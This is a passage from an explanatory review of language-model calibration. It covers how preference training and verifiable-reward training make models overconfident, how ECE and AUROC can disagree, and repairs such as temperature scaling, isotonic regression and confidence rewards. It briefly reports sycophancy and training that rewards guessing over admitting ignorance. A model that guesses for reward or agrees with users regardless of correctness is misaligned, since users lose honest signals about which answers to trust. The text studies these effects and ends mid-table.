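Reward models usually assume that the share of people who prefer one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the first answer's reward minus the second's. A lead of 1 therefore means 73% of people prefer the first answer. If the reference model is evenly split between the two, training with β = 1 raises the first answer's probability to 0.73, the same as the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.5 the probability is 0.88, and with β = 0.1 it is above 0.999. DPO uses the same β and reference model and has the same ideal result.

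*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) discusses this effect as preference collapse, in which the model favours the preferred answer by a larger margin than people do. Preference data can make it worse when it records only one person's choice for each pair of answers. The chosen answer then has 100% of the votes, so a larger reward lead always fits that pair better.

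Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They measured calibration in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One test had 2,000 questions from general, medical and elementary science collections, and the other had 2,000 school science questions from ARC-Challenge:

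| Model | Training, as labelled | Mixed questions: accuracy | ECE | School science: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | 62% | 0.195 | 78% | 0.121 |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | 43% | 0.142 | 52% | 0.085 |
| OLMo-2-7B | DPO | 62% | 0.156 | 66% | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 63% | 0.201 | 76% | 0.132 |

All four models had an ECE of at least 0.14 on the mixed questions. Every model was more accurate and had a lower ECE on the school science questions, so the difficulty of the test still affects how much harm preference training appears to do. Xiao and colleagues then used further training, one of the repairs covered in the next section, to lower the ECE on the mixed questions to between 0.024 and 0.065.

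These results show that the four models were poorly calibrated, but are weaker evidence that preference training caused it. Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, yet they chose these models partly because their calibration was notably poor. Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests, but they left it out, partly because its training stages weren't clearly separated.

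Vicuna is also a doubtful example of RLHF. The paper's appendix describes fine-tuning it on about 125,000 user-shared conversations and doesn't mention a reward model. If that description is complete, Vicuna's ECE of 0.142 arose without preference training. The three Mistral versions are better evidence of how preference training affects calibration because they isolate the DPO stage.

### Shifted confidence and lost discrimination

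Preference training can raise every confidence in a similar way, which leaves discrimination intact, or it can change which answers have the highest confidence, which reduces discrimination. ECE can be worse in the first case even though the second does more lasting harm.

Suppose a calibrated base model answers 1,000 two-choice questions, half with 0.90 confidence and half with 0.60. Preference training then gives every chosen answer a reward lead of 1, with β = 0.5. The confidences become 0.985 and 0.917, but the model's choices stay the same. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, while its AUROC stays at 0.70 because the group more likely to be correct still has the higher confidence. Anyone who knew the size of the shift could reverse it.

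Now suppose the reward model only gives this lead to half the answers in each group, for a reason unrelated to correctness, such as a familiar phrase in the chosen option. Some answers that are right 60% of the time now have a confidence of 0.917, while some that are right 90% of the time still have 0.90:

| | Confidences | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.90, 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
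| Every answer shifted | 0.985, 0.917 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Half the answers shifted | 0.985, 0.917, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The uneven shift has half the ECE of the even shift but worse discrimination. Someone who sees only the confidences cannot restore the original order of the answers without knowing which ones contained the familiar phrase. ECE detects the overconfidence in both cases, but it scores the uneven shift as better, even though that shift is worse for a user who wants to know which answers to check.

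Rewards can also affect wording. If people tend to choose confident-sounding answers, a reward model fitted to their choices will learn to favour confident wording. Suppose the reference model hedges on 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the reward is 1 higher for confident wording than for hedged wording, and β is 0.5, the formula reduces these shares to 3% and 17%. If a hedge counts as low confidence and its absence as high confidence, the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

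In this example, preference training rewards confident wording equally for right and wrong answers. It still reduces discrimination because readers see only whether the model hedged, and hedges have become rare. A hedge is now a stronger warning, since wrong answers are five times as likely as correct ones to contain one, up from three times, but most wrong answers no longer contain a hedge. An evaluator who could see the model's probability of hedging on each answer would find the answers ranked in the same order as before training. Preference training can therefore damage the uncertainty a model expresses more than its underlying probabilities.

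A reward can also make a model hedge too much. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions that models sometimes do this after RLHF, even on safe requests. OpenAI attributes some undesired behaviour after RLHF to incomplete instructions for the people who compared answers. Hedging on every answer is as uninformative as always stating the base rate, because neither shows which answers are more likely to be correct.

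### Training on answers that can be checked

Reasoning models also learn from rewards, but many of these rewards come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code. Although these rewards don't depend on people's preference for confident wording, the training can still make a model overconfident.

Return to the question where one answer is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. If the model gives the first answer with probability p and earns 1 for a correct answer, its expected reward is

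0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

The reward keeps rising until p = 1, whereas the log loss was lowest at p = 0.7. The model earns the most reward by always choosing the more likely answer. Its token probability then shows how often it will give that answer, and is no longer a good estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about whole responses. Without a term that rewards variety, an optimal model gives wrong responses a probability of zero, so nothing in the reward encourages it to keep some probability on alternatives in case its favourite is wrong. The paper also claims that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward.

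The test used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. If six of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response gets a score of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about 0.6, and each wrong one gets about −1.7. These scores depend only on whether the responses are correct.

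Averaging the results over five mathematics tests and three programming tests gives:

| Confidence | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| Mathematics, verbalized | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Programming | 44.2% → 51.4% | 0.339 → 0.287 | 0.698 → 0.767 |

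(Two of the averages for token probability differ from the printed ones, which don't match the results for the separate tests.)

ECE can improve while discrimination gets worse, as happened with verbalized confidence on mathematics. After training, the AUROC was 0.532, so the stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, ECE improved slightly, from 0.115 to 0.105, but AUROC fell from 0.566 to 0.475, which means that wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than correct ones.

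ECE fell because accuracy rose by 11 points while average confidence rose by only about 5. The confidence estimate assumes that the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, in which case its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.90 before training and 0.95 after. ECE fell even though the model became more confident and less able to indicate which answers were wrong.

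Token probability lost much less discrimination than verbalized confidence did, and AUROC improved on all three programming tests. All these results come from one model, and two of the mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, so small differences may be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues describe the overall effect as a severe loss of calibration, but the average ECE improved in all three rows of the table. Their case rests partly on positive calibration error, which adds up the ECE terms only for bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probability on mathematics, positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition, this measure can't exceed ECE, but 0.362 is higher than either version of the ECE after training, so the reported rise is poor evidence that overconfidence got worse.

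They also report that average confidence on AIME24, one of the mathematics tests, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. These averages are too high to be consistent with the accuracy and ECE they report for the same test, so only the direction of the changes is useful. A narrower range of confidence doesn't by itself reduce AUROC, but it may produce more ties between rounded confidence scores.

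Their theoretical explanation has a similar weakness. They argue that when a model is overconfident, changes that improve its accuracy conflict with changes that improve its calibration. If more confident responses are more often correct, training the model to favour correct responses will also raise its confidence, which needs to fall. But they hold accuracy fixed when deriving the effect on calibration. Accuracy also rises during this training, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks whenever accuracy rises faster, as it did on average in their tests.

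### Evidence that the effect varies

A model's confidence can still be useful after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Tian and colleagues (2023) among the evidence that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probability in post-trained models. One possible reason is that preference training directly changes the probability of an answer but may have less effect on a number the model states afterwards as a separate output. In the previous section, stated confidence also had a slightly lower ECE than token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama models.

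The opposite held for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where its verbalized confidence had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than its token probability, both before and after GRPO. Asking a model to state its confidence therefore does not reliably avoid the effects of post-training.

Calibration can also differ greatly between models on the same questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, using the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where its average confidence was 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. The two models differ in much more than preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it does show that one figure for the damage to calibration can't apply to every model.

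More recent models still have calibration problems. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models released since late 2024. In one task, the models filled gaps in proofs made of equations and reported their confidence. The proofs were checked mechanically, which avoids the uncertainty of a human or AI grader. Many of the models were miscalibrated, and overconfidence was especially pronounced. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that simply accepting answers above a confidence threshold is unreliable. However, they compared finished models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the overconfidence came from preference training.

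Other parts of post-training may contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame both RLHF and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This may help explain Claude Sonnet 4's high confidence on HaluEval, where the prompt told it that it had written the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If a model becomes more confident when the user agrees with it, its confidence depends partly on something that may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

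Benchmark scoring can add to the problem. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance. Training models to do well on such benchmarks encourages them to guess, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell a guess from something the model knows.

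It is hard to find out how these effects combine in current commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Outside researchers can test the finished models, but companies rarely release the base versions, so usually only the developer can repeat the comparison OpenAI published for GPT-4.

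## What rescaling and calibration training repair

Developers can repair poor calibration by adjusting a finished model's confidences or by training the model further. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* calls the adjustment post-hoc calibration. Either method can lower the ECE, but a lower ECE may only mean that confidence now matches accuracy on average. Someone judging a single answer also needs to know whether its confidence has become more informative.

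### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence with a single number, the temperature T. It works on the log-odds of a confidence c, which are 0 at a confidence of 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. The method divides the log-odds by T and converts the result back into a confidence:

new c = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T)), where L = log(c / (1 − c)).

A temperature T above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away from 0.5. The developer tries different values of T on a set of answers already marked right or wrong, keeps the one that gives the lowest log loss, and uses it for all later answers.

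Preference training raised the model's confidence to 0.985 on one group of 500 answers and 0.917 on another group of 500, but it was right on only 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. The corresponding log-odds are 4.20 and 2.41. Log loss is lowest at T = 2.6, and dividing the log-odds by 2.6 gives 1.61 and 0.92, or confidences of 0.83 and 0.72. This reduces the ECE from 0.20 to 0.09.

The rest of the error remains because preference training had added 2 to the log-odds of every answer, and dividing the log-odds can't remove that shift. Fitting a second parameter that adds a constant to the log-odds would recover 0.90 and 0.60 exactly.

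### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy shouldn't fall as confidence rises. The developer sorts the graded answers by confidence and computes the accuracy at each confidence level. Wherever accuracy is lower than at the level before, the method merges the two levels and assigns them their combined accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy never falls from one level to the next.

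Suppose there are 100 answers at each of five levels:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Accuracy falls between 0.6 and 0.7, so those two levels merge. A later answer with a stated confidence of 0.7 gets 0.525.

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, while temperature scaling can only flatten or sharpen the confidence distribution. But isotonic regression needs more data. If the five most confident answers in the marked set all happen to be correct, it gives them a confidence of 1, and later answers at that level will also get 1.

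### What a map from confidence to confidence can't add

Both methods map each confidence to a new one. If the map is strictly increasing, every pair of answers keeps its order, so the AUROC can't change. Answers that start with the same confidence still share one afterwards. Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing where it merges levels, and the new ties can change the AUROC slightly. In the table above, the merge raises it by 0.004 on the answers used for fitting, because it ties two levels that were in the wrong order.

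To see what this means for a user, compare the overconfident model with one that gives the same answers but always states 0.95. Both are right 75% of the time and both start with an ECE of 0.20:

| System | Repair | Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | None | 0.985, 0.917 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.219 |
| Overconfident | Temperature scaling | 0.83, 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.174 |
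| Overconfident | Isotonic regression | 0.90, 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Constant | None | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| Constant | Either method | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |

Suppose again that checking an answer costs 1 and letting a wrong one through costs 4. Before any repair, a company using either system lets everything through and pays 1,000 for 250 errors. After isotonic regression, the company using the overconfident model checks the answers with a confidence of 0.60, lets through those at 0.90, and pays 700. Temperature scaling leaves an ECE of 0.09 but leads to the same decisions, so the company also pays 700. The constant system has a perfect ECE after its repair, but each unchecked answer has an expected cost of 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as a check, so the company using it still pays 1,000 whether or not it checks the answers.

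On questions with more than two options, however, temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence. It usually raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides the results by their total. If two answers each have a confidence of 0.6, but one has a single alternative at 0.4 and the other has three alternatives sharing the 0.4 equally, a temperature of 2 changes their confidences to 0.55 and 0.41. The difference comes from the alternatives' probabilities, which the original confidence left out, and nothing in the method ensures that the new order is better than the old one.

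A map also fits only the mix of questions used to choose it. In Michael and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was about equally confident on logic puzzles and reading questions, but it got most of the puzzles wrong and nearly all of the reading questions right. A map that uses only confidence would give both kinds of question about the same adjusted confidence. A local correction such as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's can treat them differently because it also uses the question.

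### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can go further, because it can change which answers get high confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason in writing, answer, and then state a confidence q. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

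p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09.

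Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and lose nothing. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of success would lose 0.21 on average.

Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the squared error. With the log score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct and is stated with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would do better, with a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules avoid this problem if the correctness reward has enough weight.

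The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. One version trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which gave the model a reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other collections of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions:

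| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other collections: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

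On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50 for the model trained only for correctness, which was 63% accurate. A model that always stated about 100% confidence would get these scores, so this one seems to have done that. Rescaling could have brought its ECE close to 0 without helping anyone find the wrong answers. The confidence reward lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC to 0.69, so the stated confidence became a better guide to which answers were right.

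Outside HotpotQA, the AUROC was almost the same (0.68), but the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but it was far from the model's actual accuracy. Rescaling can often reduce this kind of error if the developer has a set of graded answers from the new subject.

The gain on HotpotQA itself was less unusual than it looks from the ECE. The answer token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 achieved with the confidence reward. Their ECE was 0.36, but Damani and colleagues didn't test how much rescaling would lower it. On the other datasets, the AUROC of the token probabilities was only 0.60, so the advantage of the confidence reward was clearer.

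On mathematics, the confidence reward also gave a lower ECE than the correctness reward (0.10 versus 0.26). A variant first trained to imitate examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

### Long answers

The confidence reward gives a fairly small bonus for distinguishing more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its history answers and 50% of its dosage answers. Its average reward is (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53 if it states those figures as its confidence, and 0.49 if it always states 0.70.

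The signal can be even harder to learn from when an answer contains many claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains models to attach a confidence to each claim in a long response. The paper calls the Brier reward "weak and brittle" for this purpose. Two responses to the same question usually make different claims, so the difference between their rewards mostly reflects what they claim rather than which one had better confidence. When Liu and Wang combined correctness and calibration in one reward, the model tended to become confident in everything.

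In an alternative method, another language model keeps the claims fixed but raises the confidence of supported claims and lowers the confidence of unsupported ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the original model to prefer the corrected version. A later stage rewards correct claims but doesn't train on the words and numbers that express confidence.

The results were mixed. On FactBench, a collection of factual requests, the complete procedure reduced the ECE from 0.162 to 0.136 and raised the AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, it raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676.

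### Training the order of responses

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train only how responses rank by confidence, not the level of confidence. They compute an AUROC among several responses to the same question, average it over questions, and call the result AUC. They measure confidence as the average log-probability per token, which isn't an estimate of the chance of being correct, so it has no ECE.

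During GRPO training on mathematics, accuracy rose steadily while AUC fell. Wang and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO compares responses. They show that its updates increase the average gap in confidence between right and wrong responses, regardless of which gaps are already large enough.

Suppose one pair of responses has a gap of 1 and another has a gap of 0.1, so the correct response is ahead in both. An update changes the gaps to 3 and −0.5. The total gap rises from 1.1 to 2.5, which is progress by GRPO's standard, but the second pair is in the wrong order and AUC falls from 1 to 0.5.

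Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) replaces the plain gap t with a loss of log(1 + e^(−t/τ)), where τ is a fixed setting. With τ = 0.5, the update in the example raises the total loss from 0.73 to 1.32, so training would discourage it. The loss also weights wrongly ordered pairs most heavily. A pair with a gap of −0.5 gets a weight of 0.73, while a pair with a gap of 1 gets 0.12.

CAPO also filters out correct responses that have very low probability under the original model, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that have very high probability, because they may contain one small mistake. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early. Adding the filter alone to GRPO did not improve its AUC.

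On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after CAPO, and one with 1.5 billion had 0.63 and 0.78. Accuracy was similar or better after CAPO. When a program used confidence to choose among several responses to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the larger model's accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 60.

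Wang and colleagues prove that GRPO's objective can improve without AUC improving, which is weaker than their claim that GRPO inevitably lowers AUC. The evidence that AUC falls comes from their experiments, all of which are on mathematics.

CAPO changes the confidence of particular responses, but AUC compares only correct and incorrect responses to the same question. When a model gets a question wrong every time, there is no correct response to compare with, so a high AUC doesn't show whether the model is less confident on the questions it always gets wrong.

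### Teaching models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on a question before answering it, and tested what the models learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning.

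Yax and colleagues measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They also computed output consistency, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly across the options. To calculate it, they divided the entropy of the option probabilities by the logarithm of the number of options and subtracted the result from 1.

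A model's output consistency can be high even when its accuracy is very low. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its output consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

Yax and colleagues added a small set of adjustable parameters to each model and a linear readout that turned the model's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. They trained this predictor to minimize its squared error, five times for each model on each of five datasets (two of the question collections came in versions with four and ten options). They held out whole topics for testing, such as philosophy or ophthalmology. The adjusted network could no longer answer questions, so the original model was still needed to answer them.

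The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the held-out topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after, and it improved for every model and dataset. Part of the increase may come from a change in measurement, since the models stated their confidence in words before training, while the later confidence was read from their internal state.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence tracked output consistency more closely than accuracy, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.81. Accuracy was near 0 on many questions because the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and the predictor was far too confident on many of these. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate of random guessing. On arithmetic questions with four options, the trained confidence tracked accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency.

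Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the science and medical questions, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic. The arithmetic topics closely resemble one another, so the held-out questions were much like those used in training. To check whether this was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every predictor on all five datasets:

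| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

They also measured how close in meaning each of about 38,600 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the predicted accuracy tended to match output consistency instead of true accuracy. The predictions began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. They began to track accuracy later, and mainly on questions close to the training data.

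Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency is the best general evidence a model has of whether its answer is correct, because a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. On questions similar to the training data, the predictor can also learn where the model tends to fail, as an outside observer could from the model's record.

Calibration training can produce excellent average calibration and still miss errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one of four options in each of 1,000 questions, and the favoured option is correct in 800 of them. A predictor that can use only the model's consistency minimizes its squared error by predicting the average accuracy, 0.78, for every question. That is 19 points below the model's accuracy on the 800 and 77 points above its accuracy on the 200. The predictions are right on average, but a user can't use them to identify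 the 200 questions that the model usually gets wrong.

Consistency is still useful, because a model that spreads its probability over several options is often unsure for good reason. Trained confidence was also far better than verbalized confidence, even on unfamiliar topics. But Yax and colleagues report correlations rather than ECE, so the size of the remaining calibration error is unknown. They also tested only fairly small models, compressed to save memory, on factual questions with fixed options. Written reasoning might reveal some errors that a direct answer would not.

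### Are confident errors fragile?

If a model's confident errors were fragile, an evaluator could find them by making small changes to the input and checking whether the answer changes. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) considers the alternative that a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 brings it toward 2, whatever the starting number, and it returns toward 2 after any disturbance. If the correct answer must be below 1, the process still settles on 2 and is wrong every time.

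Okutomi picked 40 yes-or-no items that GPT-4.1-mini answered confidently and correctly, and 40 that it answered confidently but wrongly. He then ran the same items through three open-weight models, adding small random noise to the input and measuring how much the internal state moved. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average movement was 16.8 for the items GPT-4.1-mini got right and 17.1 for those it got wrong. The other two models also showed no clear difference.

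This fits the idea of stable errors but is weak evidence for it. The errors were GPT-4.1-mini's, and the models Okutomi probed may have answered those items correctly or with little confidence. With 40 items in each group, the Llama result is also too uncertain to rule out a difference of about half a standard deviation. Okutomi says the test doesn't isolate each model's own confident errors or exclude a role for instability in general.

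He also tried a repair that needs no training, a prompt that told GPT-4.1-mini to criticize its answer and allowed it to abstain. This reduced the share of items with a confident error from 21.1% to 6.4%. But the model answered only 57% of the 532 items, and the share answered correctly fell from 63.9% to 38.5%. Accuracy on the items it answered rose by only 3.5 points, so much of the improvement came from answering less. In some subjects, such as entertainment and literature, the results got worse even on a score that gives partial credit for abstaining.

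### Confidences that contradict one another

A model's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If a model gives 80% to one answer and 70% to an incompatible one, we can tell without an answer key that at least one of those confidences is wrong. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) turn such requirements into tests in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

A model's confidences in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1, and they should stay the same when someone rephrases the question. Two further tests use two-step questions, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" The model's confidence in getting both steps right should equal its confidence in naming the director correctly times its confidence in naming the right country once it has the right director. It also shouldn't be more confident about the full question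 than about the easier version that names the director, a requirement Matta and colleagues call entailment monotonicity.

The main tests used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and measured its confidence in three ways. The first was verbalized confidence, and the second was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. In the third, called SliCK, the model answered each question 16 times, and the confidence in an answer was the share of responses that agreed with it.

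Verbalized confidence was nearly always close to 100%, even for several incompatible answers to one question. The confidences in those answers should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average. Verbalized confidence looked good on the product test, with an average error of 0.06, because multiplying confidences close to 1 gives a product that is also close to 1. SliCK's average error was 0.257, and it was more confident about the full question than about the easier one in 31.0% of cases.

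Matta and colleagues interpret these violations as incoherence in the model itself, but some of them could have other causes. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Smith directed a film and certain that Smith was born in France, so it is 95% confident that the film's director was born in France. If someone tells it that the director was Jones, about whom it knows little, its confidence in its best guess for the country may drop to 30%. The model was wrong about the director and fails the test, even though its probabilities don't contradict one another.

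Chance variation in sampling also adds some violations. If a model's most common answer has an 80% probability on both questions, and each question is sampled 16 times, that answer will have a higher share on the full question about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that more samples make violations clearer, but the result they cite comes from the rephrasing test.

They also looked at changes that lower calibration error, which they measure with the root-mean-square version of ECE. In smaller tests of up to 200 questions per task, using SliCK:

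| Change | Calibration error | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step | 0.271 → 0.212 | Product error 0.244 → 0.144; difference between rephrasings 0.498 → 0.488 |
| RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | 0.365 → 0.325 | Product error 15% worse |
| 16 samples instead of 4, averaged over six models | 0.436 → 0.339 | Difference between rephrasings 0.438 → 0.508 |

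None of the three changes removed the structural violations, and RLHF also lowered the AUROC from 0.591 to 0.498. But step-by-step reasoning cut the product error by 41%, so the abstract's claim that such changes leave the violations as they were is too strong.

The study doesn't show incoherence alongside a good calibration score. In the main tests, the calibration errors were 0.251 for SliCK, 0.700 for the probability of "True" and 0.778 for verbalized confidence, so all three would have failed an ordinary calibration test. Two very small Llama models had verbalized calibration errors of 0.074 and 0.000, but they apparently got no answers right, and a model that is always wrong can score perfectly by always stating a confidence of 0.

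Rescaling can lower calibration error without changing the rate of entailment violations. A strictly increasing map keeps the order of all confidences, so a model that is more confident about the full question than about the easier one will still be more confident about it after rescaling. A developer could fit such a map to SliCK's confidences and lower the calibration error, but the rate of entailment violations would still be 31.0%.

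## Whether the words users read carry the measured confidence

Every score discussed so far is calculated from a number, such as a token probability, a stated percentage or the share of repeated answers that agree. Most chatbot replies contain no such number. A user who asks how often to take a drug may be told "Take it twice a day" and have to judge from those words alone how far to trust the answer. A low ECE helps this user only if the wording conveys the confidence that the evaluator scored and the user interprets it that way.

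### From a probability to a belief

System B, from the earlier example, was right on 90% of history questions and 50% of dosage questions, and its confidence was exactly 90% on the first and 50% on the second. If those confidences are token probabilities and the model writes every answer as a flat statement, its ECE is still 0 and its Brier score is still 0.17. But a reader who goes only by the wording, and takes a flat statement to be 95% certain, is overconfident by 25 points on average. The Brier score of the reader's beliefs is 0.27.

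A reader who knew the model's overall record could do better by assigning every answer a 70% chance of being correct, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. No reader could improve that score to 0.17 from the wording alone, because the wording is the same for history and dosages even though the model's probabilities separated the two subjects.

Errors can also arise before and after this step. The internal signal may be a poor guide to accuracy, for example when a model makes the same mistake every time. Readers may also take "probably" to mean something other than what the model's developer intended. These errors sometimes cancel. If a model is 90% confident where it is right 70% of the time, but tends to write "probably", its readers may end up 70% confident by accident. The calibration of readers' beliefs therefore has to be measured separately from that of the model's probabilities.

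### Faithful wording and calibrated wording

Wording is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, and calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. To measure the first property, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give each claim in a response a decisiveness between 0 and 1. This is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim judging only by the response. They then compare it with the model's confidence in the claim:

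faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the response

Their example is a response that says Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose readers would give the first claim a probability of 1 and the second 0.5, while the model's confidence is 1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Its faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8. The response loses 0.2 because it hedges the birth year more than the model's confidence warrants.

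A model can have either property without the other. Suppose one model always gives the same answer when asked the same question again, writes "certainly" each time, and is right on 70% of questions. A second model writes "probably" before every answer, which readers take as 70%. On half the questions it gives the same answer every time and is always right. On the other half it gives its answer only 40% of the time and is right 40% of the time:

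| | Model's confidence | Wording read as | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Gap between wording and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
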